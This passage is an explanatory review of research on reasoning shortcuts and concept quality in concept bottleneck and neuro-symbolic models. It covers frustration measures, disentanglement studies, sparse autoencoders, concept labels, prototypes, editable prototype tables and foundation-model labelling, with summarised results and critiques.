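F = average of p(1 − p) × g gᵀ

sim(u, v) = uᵀFv / √(uᵀFu × vᵀFv)

where p is the network's probability of "yes" for an input and g is the gradient, which shows how small changes in the activations would affect the answer. They average over inputs for which p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Two directions are similar under this measure if moving along either one affects uncertain answers in the same way.

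#### Treasure, headlines and seabirds

In the first test, a model had to decide whether a treasure lay within a certain distance, using only the distances to the two poles as named concepts. The test used 50 simulated round Earths and 50 flat ones. The task-aligned score was higher for round Earths (p = 0.0054), while the score based on ordinary angles did not differ significantly (p = 0.118).

It isn't clear that the task-aligned score was detecting the intended conflict. At any fixed depth, one of the two distances falls as the other rises, but the simulation draws depths evenly from the surface to the centre. Over all depths, their covariance is about +0.05, so they rise and fall together slightly. The researchers also chose the range from 0.2 to 0.8 because it gave the strongest result in this test, though other ranges gave results in the same direction.

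They next derived the highest accuracy possible from the known concepts when all concepts follow a normal distribution and the answer depends on a weighted sum of them:

accuracy = ½ + (1/π) × arctan √[(T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / N]

T₁ is the strength of the signal in the known concepts, and T₃ is the strength of the part of the missing signal that can be recovered from them. T₂ is positive if those two signals reinforce each other and negative if they conflict. N combines random noise with the rest of the missing signal. If T₁ and N are both 1 and the missing concepts are unrelated to the known ones, the limit is 75%. If T₁ and N are still 1 but T₃ is 0.25, the limit rises to 81% when T₂ is 0.5 and falls to 65% when T₂ is −0.5. A missing concept that is related to the known ones can therefore raise or lower the limit compared with an unrelated one. The sign of T₂ also depends on the weights in the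 task, so frustration doesn't necessarily lower the limit.

In 600 artificial datasets of this kind, CBMs were less accurate and predicted the known concepts less well when missing concepts conflicted with known ones. Ordinary networks were about as accurate whether the missing concepts conflicted with or reinforced the known ones. The task-aligned score was higher under conflict, but this result is hard to interpret. The best possible predictor for such data has a gradient that always points along the same line, so every similarity is exactly 1 or −1 and the formula can never indicate a conflict. The higher scores must therefore have come from the trained networks' departures from the best predictor.

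The last tests used real data for two tasks. One was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines using positive sentiment, negative sentiment and sentiment intensity. Positive and negative sentiment are opposed, but both increase with intensity. The other task was to tell gulls from terns using white upperparts, a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern. For each task, the researchers trained one CBM with the first two concepts and another with all three. Including the third concept reduced the task-aligned frustration between the first two, but ordinary angles showed no difference.

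The p-value was 0.0488 in both tasks, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Each comparison used only ten pairs of models, whose training sets largely overlapped. This is weak evidence for a general method of finding missing concepts, and none of the experiments used a symbolic module.

### Separated factors and visual puzzles

When the vocabulary covers the task, representing each human factor separately might still help with reasoning. Disentanglement research has tested this, mostly with neural networks instead of symbolic modules.

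In an early study, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) compared six methods on seven datasets. They measured how efficiently a classifier learned to recover the true factors by dividing its accuracy with 100 examples by its accuracy with 10,000. Discouragingly, better disentanglement did not reliably improve this ratio. They cautioned, however, that the methods often failed to disentangle the factors in the first place.

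The next year, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues tried a harder task, modelled on the picture puzzles in IQ tests, in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019). Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the model chooses among six candidates to fill the gap. In every row, between one and three factors, such as colour or size, stay the same. The researchers trained 360 encoders without labels and 3,600 reasoning networks on the encoders' outputs.

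Disentanglement scores correlated strongly with accuracy early in training but only weakly at the end. Van Steenkiste and colleagues conclude that separated factors let a network learn from fewer examples, though the advantage lasted for up to 640,000 puzzles (20,000 training steps of 32 new puzzles each). *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment on one of the two datasets with encoders that had some supervision, and again found a benefit only with smaller samples. *DAReN* (2021) trained the encoder and the reasoning network together and reported improvements in both disentanglement and reasoning.

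#### The dispute over what helped

Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, argue that the earlier studies credited the wrong property. They trained 360 disentangling encoders and 360 with BYOL, a general method that trains an encoder to give similar representations to altered copies of an image. The table shows the accuracy of the best encoder of each kind with two types of reasoning network, followed by that encoder's disentanglement score.

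| Images | Encoder | Relation network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes | Disentangling | 84.8% (0.60) | 87.0% (0.68) |
| 3DShapes | BYOL | 87.1% (0.13) | 88.0% (0.12) |
| Abstract dSprites | Disentangling | 68.7% (0.29) | 66.4% (0.29) |
| Abstract dSprites | BYOL | 72.2% (0.13) | 78.1% (0.13) |

BYOL's representations were much less disentangled, but it did at least as well in every case. However, only the 12-point gap in the last column is clearly larger than the variation between reasoning networks.

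Informativeness, measured by how accurately a linear classifier could recover the factors, predicted success. Among disentangling encoders on 3DShapes, its correlation with the relation network's accuracy was 0.86 after 10,000 steps, compared with 0.57 for the best disentanglement score. Among encoders of similar informativeness, disentanglement's correlation with accuracy was 0.09 to 0.28 after 1,000 steps and about zero after 10,000. Disentanglement still had a small early benefit, but most of its apparent advantage arose because disentangled encoders also tended to be more informative.

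This is good evidence that a neural reasoner doesn't need separated factors, but it applies poorly to symbolic modules. A linear classifier or a neural network can combine all of an encoder's outputs to recover "red", whereas a fixed rule needs one symbol for it. A decision tree tests one output at a time, so it may need many splits, and therefore many examples, to recover "red".

The puzzles also suited human categories by design. Van Steenkiste and colleagues reduced the 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions to four each so that people could tell them apart, and the rules used these same values. If the rules had required two objects to share the same position out of 32, four zones would have been too coarse, because two objects in the same zone would match only one time in eight.

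#### New combinations

Separated factors should also make it easier to handle new combinations, such as a blue cube after training on blue spheres and red cubes. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes the evidence for this as mixed or limited.

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, showed that even perfectly separated concepts may not be enough for a network to handle new combinations of them. They gave a network the horizontal and vertical position of a blurry spot as separate inputs and trained it to draw the spot. Training included every horizontal and every vertical position, but no spots in the central region. When asked for a spot there, the network drew several, combining pictures it had learned. Its later layers had mixed the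 two positions together. The network succeeded when the researchers forced it to turn each position into pixels separately before combining them.

The fault lay in the module, not the concepts, because a program that draws a spot at given coordinates would not have this problem. *FlowComposer* (2026) tested the recognition of new pairings of attributes and objects in photographs, and found that separating attributes from objects helped even when the separation was imperfect. Removing the part of the network that separates them lowered the scores on every dataset.

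### Readable features that lose to simple baselines

Sparse autoencoders, used mainly on language models, provide another test of whether readable features are useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used their features to classify text. The features beat standard methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used in training. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations, and the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. One reason for these weak results may be that the autoencoders don't learn the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues,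 2026) found that, on artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features but still explained about 71% of the variation in the activations.

Most of these tasks were not symbolic. They required a classifier to label a text, with no rules or search, so they don't show how the same features would work in a planner or solver. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders may be poor tools for acting on concepts people already have but are especially good at finding ones they lack. This would reconcile many of the negative results with the positive ones. It also fits the frustration experiments, where unnamed features signalled that a concept was missing. A person would still have to work out what the missing concept was and add it to the rules.

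## What helps a representation pass both tests, and at what cost?

An encoder passes both tests only if it keeps different concepts apart and gives each the right name. A fitted module needs only the separation, but a fixed module and a human reader also need the right names. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues trace this distinction to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argued in 1990 that giving horses and cats different symbols does not make either symbol mean "horse". Most remedies for reasoning shortcuts are much better at either separating concepts or naming them, and getting the names right usually takes human work.

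### Concept labels

Concept labels help a representation pass both tests. They improve concept alignment directly, and they help a fixed module because its rules use the same names as the labels. In the experiments that Marconato and colleagues collected, labels removed the shortcuts on digit sums, patterns of shapes and CLEVR scenes, but not on dashcam images.

The number of concept labels needed depends on the encoder. An encoder that processes the whole image at once can get every labelled combination of concepts right and still misread the others, so in the worst case people would have to label every combination. An encoder that processes each object separately needs far fewer labels, because once it has learned to recognize a 7, it can recognize a 7 next to any other digit. Labels help less with a fitted module, which can still learn a wrong rule from correct concepts.

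### Several tasks with the same concepts

Training on several tasks at once leaves fewer wrong maps that fit all the labels. Marconato and colleagues give an example with two training pairs of handwritten digits, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. The table shows how many maps fit the labels, assuming that one network classifies each digit separately as a value from 0 to 9.

| Labels for each pair | Maps that fit | Shortcuts |
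|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60 | 59 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is greater | 15 | 14 |
| Sum and product | 4 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | 0 |

They write that the sum and the product together leave only the correct map, but this is not quite right for these two pairs, because swapping the values of 4 and 5 changes neither answer. The comparison removes the remaining shortcuts, since 4 is not greater than 5. Two more training sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, would have removed all 59 shortcuts without a new task.

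Extra tasks improve task alignment first, because the encoder has to support several rules. Concept alignment then improves only if the tasks depend on the differences between the concepts. Somebody also has to supply the answers for every task, and no efficient general method exists for finding tasks that remove all the shortcuts.

Adding a rule can take less work. If a traffic program also states that red and green lights are never on together, the encoder can no longer freely use "red light" to represent pedestrians, as long as pedestrians and green lights appear together in the data. But somebody has to know which rule is missing. The addition task has no missing rule, because any further constraint would change what addition means.

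### Remedies that need no concept labels

Reconstruction adds a second network that redraws the input from the concepts. If the encoder gave 3 and 5 the same symbol, that symbol would not determine which digit to draw, so training favours a different symbol for each digit. But consistently swapped symbols, as in the XOR flip, still allow perfect drawings. If reconstruction worked perfectly, it would leave only one-to-one maps. By the earlier counts, that would remove both shortcuts from the task with four sums, and reduce the number of shortcuts from 35 to 1 when training pairs even digits with even and odd with odd. Photographs are harder to reconstruct, because redrawing a pedestrian requires separating the person from the background, which may take outlines or bounding boxes.

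An entropy term rewards the encoder for using all combinations of concepts about equally often across a batch of images. It is easy to add and discourages the encoder from using only a few symbols, but nobody has proved that it reduces the number of shortcuts. When a concept is rare, the term also encourages the encoder to predict it too often.

Contrastive learning makes slightly altered copies of an image and trains the encoder to give those copies the same concepts and other images different ones. The alterations must preserve the image's meaning, which rules out turning a 6 upside down because it becomes a 9. The method may also encourage over-clustering, since it treats photographs of two different grey cubes as images to keep apart. Marconato and colleagues list no test of it on digit sums, patterns, CLEVR or driving.

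Processing each object separately helps with both tests, and it removed every shortcut from the addition of any two digits. It requires finding the objects first, which for driving means using bounding boxes drawn by people or a detector that makes its own mistakes. Separate processing also can't prevent confusion within a single object, such as swapping "grey" and "cube".

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared several of these remedies on the task with even and odd pairs. The table gives F1 scores for the digits on a scale from 0 to 1.

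| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

Reconstruction failed even at its intended purpose, because all three systems still left seven of the ten digit values unused. The labels' failure is more surprising, because they leave no shortcuts for a network that reads each digit separately, yet training still didn't find the solution. The training sums link the even digits (0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12, 2 + 8 = 10), so the value of 4 determines the other four, and 9 determines the other odd digits in the same way.

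Andolfi and Giunchiglia conclude that the remedies match their own method only when all are used together, but their results show that entropy and labels were already enough for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks. This fits what each remedy does, since entropy keeps the digits apart and labels supply their names.

### Renaming the symbols after training

If an encoder keeps the concepts apart but gives them the wrong names, a person can rename its symbols after comparing them with some labelled images. This repairs the XOR flip and the robot arm's swapped encoder. It would also work for a game that Marconato and colleagues describe, in which an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it reaches a door. The agent may confuse the names of the two objects without playing worse, but the mistake can cause trouble in another game that uses the same concepts.

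Renaming fails if the encoder has given several concepts the same symbol. In the rsbench digit task, DeepProbLog used only about four of the ten digit values. Each value can have only one name, so even with the best renaming it would label at most about four of the ten digits correctly. Renaming also can't help the encoder whose symbols "grey" and "cube" both mean "pick this up".

Formally, the learned concepts must match the human ones except for their order and a reversible change of values. Marconato and colleagues consider this unlikely by chance. They suggest using entropy, contrastive learning or reconstruction to keep the concepts apart during training, and renaming them afterwards. Over-clustering also breaks the condition, but a person can repair it by naming every grey cluster "grey". Merging clusters in the Neural Concept Binder makes the same repair.

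### One labelled image per concept

Prototypes build the names into the encoder. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's network turns each image x into a vector z. The prototype p of a concept is the average vector of its labelled images, and the probability of concept c depends on how close z is to each prototype:

P(c | x) = exp(−‖z − p_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − p_c′‖²)

where the sum covers all the alternatives c′. If the only alternatives are 4 and 9, and an image has squared distances of 1 and 3 from their prototypes, the probability of 4 is 88%. Training rewards the network for classifying the labelled images correctly and for satisfying the rules on all the others.

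An ordinary encoder can learn its few labelled images and assign concepts to the unlabelled ones in any way that satisfies the rules. A prototype-based encoder makes every prediction by comparing an image with labelled images. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled one image per concept for the digits and patterns, and 126 dashcam images with all 21 concepts. To test how much the comparison matters, they also pretrained ordinary encoders on the same labelled images plus more than 150 altered copies.

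| Task | System | No concept labels | Ordinary encoder, pretrained | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd digits | DeepProbLog | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Even and odd digits | Semantic loss | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Even and odd digits | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Patterns | DeepProbLog | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Patterns | Semantic loss | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patterns | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
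| Dashcam images | DeepProbLog | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Prototypes had a clear advantage in concept scores on digits. On patterns, which have uniform shapes and colours, nearly all of the improvement came from the labelled images. On dashcam images, which had no altered copies, the score was still poor after 2,646 individual labels, at 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.15, although prototypes did reduce the share of unused concept values from 82% to 35%.

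In the pattern task, DeepProbLog's score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled images, and to 0.42 when two had none.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia also proved that one labelled image per concept can leave as few shortcuts as labelling every image of those concepts. The proof assumes that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype and that different concepts have different prototypes. This assumption rules out an encoder that merges concepts, so the labelled image only has to show which concept its prototype represents. Images of pedestrians at many distances and angles may not all lie closest to one prototype.

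#### Searching among the possible answers

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method still needs a training loss that encodes the rules of each task. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues replace this loss with a stored list of concept combinations that obey the rules. For example, if a pair of digits is labelled with the sum 10, the digits could be 1 and 9 or 2 and 8. The method scores several of these candidates by how well they match the prototypes, then trains the network towards the better ones.

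On even and odd digits, it read 96.4% of the digits correctly and got 93.0% of the sums right for new pairs of one even and one odd digit. An earlier search method without labelled images read 27.3% of the digits correctly and got 5.1% of the sums right. Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98% for prototypes with the semantic loss, but in this comparison the same combination read 85.4% of the digits correctly. Its standard deviation was 17.2 points over ten runs, so a single labelled image doesn't guarantee that every training run succeeds.

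Another task was to decide whether a 4×4 Sudoku was valid. The method without labelled images judged 75.8% of the boards correctly but read only 31.8% of the digits correctly. The new method judged 89.8% of the boards and read 98.6% of the digits correctly. Galván-López and colleagues conclude that the labelled images matter most, because removing them from the scoring lowered the F1 score for boards from 88.5% to 32.0%. But keeping only one candidate instead of several lowered it to 2.7%, so the search mattered at least as much. The method also needs a representative list of solutions, which may be hard to produce for a large problem.

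### A table of prototypes that people can edit

Colamonaco and colleagues use prototypes to let people check what a concept means. Their Prototype-Grounded Concept Model cuts an image into parts, such as the hair and the nose in a portrait. It compares each part with a set of learned prototypes and takes the concepts of the prototypes that match best. A second network predicts the label from the resulting yes-or-no concept values.

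The concept alignment table has one row for each prototype, showing a picture and its concepts. For example, one row pairs a small cyan metal sphere with "small", "cyan", "sphere" and "metal". The table also defines each concept by the prototypes that have it. If two prototypes have the concept "red", a part is red when it looks like either of them.

This arrangement tolerates over-clustering. If the model learns separate prototypes for grey objects in light and in shadow, the table can assign both to the concept "grey". A fixed rule would then receive the single symbol it needs, and a person could still see both kinds of example. The published experiments used a neural network as the second stage, so they did not test this with a symbolic module.

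Two steps keep the prototype pictures accurate. The model computes each prototype's vector from its picture, so the vector can't contain anything the picture lacks. Halfway through training, the model replaces each prototype picture with the most similar part of a real image.

A person who finds a faulty row can correct its concepts, delete the prototype or add a new one. Colamonaco and colleagues tested such edits on ColorMNIST+, a dataset of pairs of coloured handwritten digits. They relabelled 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s in the training data, which produced some prototypes with the wrong concept. Correcting those concepts raised balanced concept accuracy on clean test images from 92.8% to 97.8%, and deleting the prototypes raised it from 92.9% to 96.9%. Training on clean labels gave 99.2%, so both edits recovered most of the lost accuracy.

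The paper shows example rows that are easy to read. It reports no study in which people inspected a table, so it is unknown how many faulty prototypes they would find or how long that would take. The models had 30 prototypes for coloured digits, 120 for faces and 350 for birds. Adding prototypes makes the model more accurate but the table harder to check.

On coloured digits and birds, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary CBM. On CelebA's face photographs, concept accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78.5% and task accuracy from 84.0% to 83.0%. The model also still needs concept labels and a way to divide the images into parts. For birds, the researchers treated the whole photograph as one part, so you can't tell from a row whether "yellow beak" depends on the beak.

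Even a flawless table doesn't show how a neural network matches a new image to a prototype. The match may depend on lighting or texture instead of the property a person sees. Cutting out the part excludes the background, but it doesn't explain what the match is based on.

### One network output for each logical statement

Another remedy changes how the rules correct the network. In systems that allow partial truth, a network can satisfy a rule by spreading its probability over several answers. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) links each network output to one statement in a logic program and writes all the rules as rows of a matrix. When the outputs break a rule, the correction goes directly to the outputs responsible.

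Their first test removed the labels from all handwritten 6s and added a rule that an image that looks like a 9 when turned upside down is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule without learning anything about 6s by never calling a rotated image a 9. DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and NeurASP, which uses a logic solver during training, recognised none of the 6s. Takemura and Inoue's system recognised 92.3%, and DeepStochLog recognised 97.7%. When 9 was the missing digit, they scored 65.6% and 96.2% respectively.

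The second test used the four sums that allow two shortcuts (0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4), then added more sums. The table shows the percentage of digits from 0 to 4 that each system read correctly.

| System | Four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takemura and Inoue | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| NeurASP | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
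| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

About 41% of the test images show a 0 or a 1. Both shortcuts read those two digits correctly and misread every 2, 3 and 4, so a network that learns either one scores 41.1%. One-to-one grounding didn't stop the network from learning a shortcut while the sums still allowed one.

Adding 0 + 2 = 2 to the training sums leaves only the correct map. The new system still needed the other sums to get close to 100%, so its advantage is in how well it learns once the rules and data determine the concepts. DeepProbLog apparently failed to learn the training sums at all, which makes it a weak comparison. A shortcut can't explain its score, because any network that fits the four sums must classify 0 and 1 correctly.

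Takemura and Inoue acknowledge that explicit grounding isn't sufficient, since NeurASP has it but failed on the 6s. It may not be necessary either, since DeepStochLog succeeded on the same test. All their experiments used images of digits.

### Labels from foundation models

If paying people to label concepts costs too much, a vision-language model can supply the labels. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three methods. The first uses a model that represents images and text together to measure how similar an image is to a phrase such as "yellow beak". The second uses an object detector to find the beak, and the third prompts a model to answer whether the bird has a yellow beak.

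*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compared three CBMs trained on such labels against human annotations on three datasets. The researchers used concept vocabularies written by experts to give the models a fair chance, but the generated labels could still differ considerably from the human ones. The CBMs often predicted the right answer from poor concepts, and task accuracy was not strongly correlated with concept quality. For instance, a model may wrongly detect a necktie in a portrait and use it to classify the person correctly as male.

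Generated labels can therefore produce an adequate task score and still be a poor substitute for human labels. Marra and colleagues similarly warn that a CBM may inherit a pretrained model's misunderstandings along with its knowledge. The 2025 experiments used models such as CLIP, released in 2021. Current models may label images better, but only a comparison with human labels would show whether they do.

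Some of the same researchers have since combined the two sources in *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026). They use a pretrained model only to place images in a space where similar ones lie close together. Experts label the concepts in a small share of the images, and a statistical method called a Gaussian process estimates the concepts of other images from their labelled neighbours. Like prototypes, this relies on distances to labelled examples. On four datasets, the resulting concepts were more accurate than those of CBMs that used only generated labels, even when experts had labelled as little as 1% of the data. Task accuracy was about the same, so someone who measured only that could again miss the benefit of the expert labels. The method needs the pretrained model's internal representations, so it can't use a service that returns only text.

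### Choosing what to label

The Gaussian process also estimates uncertainty, so experts can label the most uncertain concepts. This is harder with neuro-symbolic predictors, which tend to be confident even about concepts they get wrong. Marconato and colleagues describe bears, a method that trains several encoders, usually five to ten, and pushes them toward different solutions. If one encoder classifies pedestrians as red lights and another does the reverse, their average is uncertain about both concepts but not about green lights, on which they agree. A person can then label the uncertain concepts first.

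A single ordinary encoder often can't represent this kind of uncertainty. For the XOR of a 1 and a 0, it should give 50% to the correct reading (1, 0) and 50% to the flipped one (0, 1). If it treats the bits as independent, it instead gives 25% to each of the four possible pairs, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which lead to the wrong answer. Training therefore pushes it toward a single reading, which may be the wrong one.

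When labels are scarce, Marconato and colleagues recommend labelling the concepts that later tasks must distinguish. For example, a car that stops for both pedestrians and red lights may not need to tell them apart, but an ambulance does.
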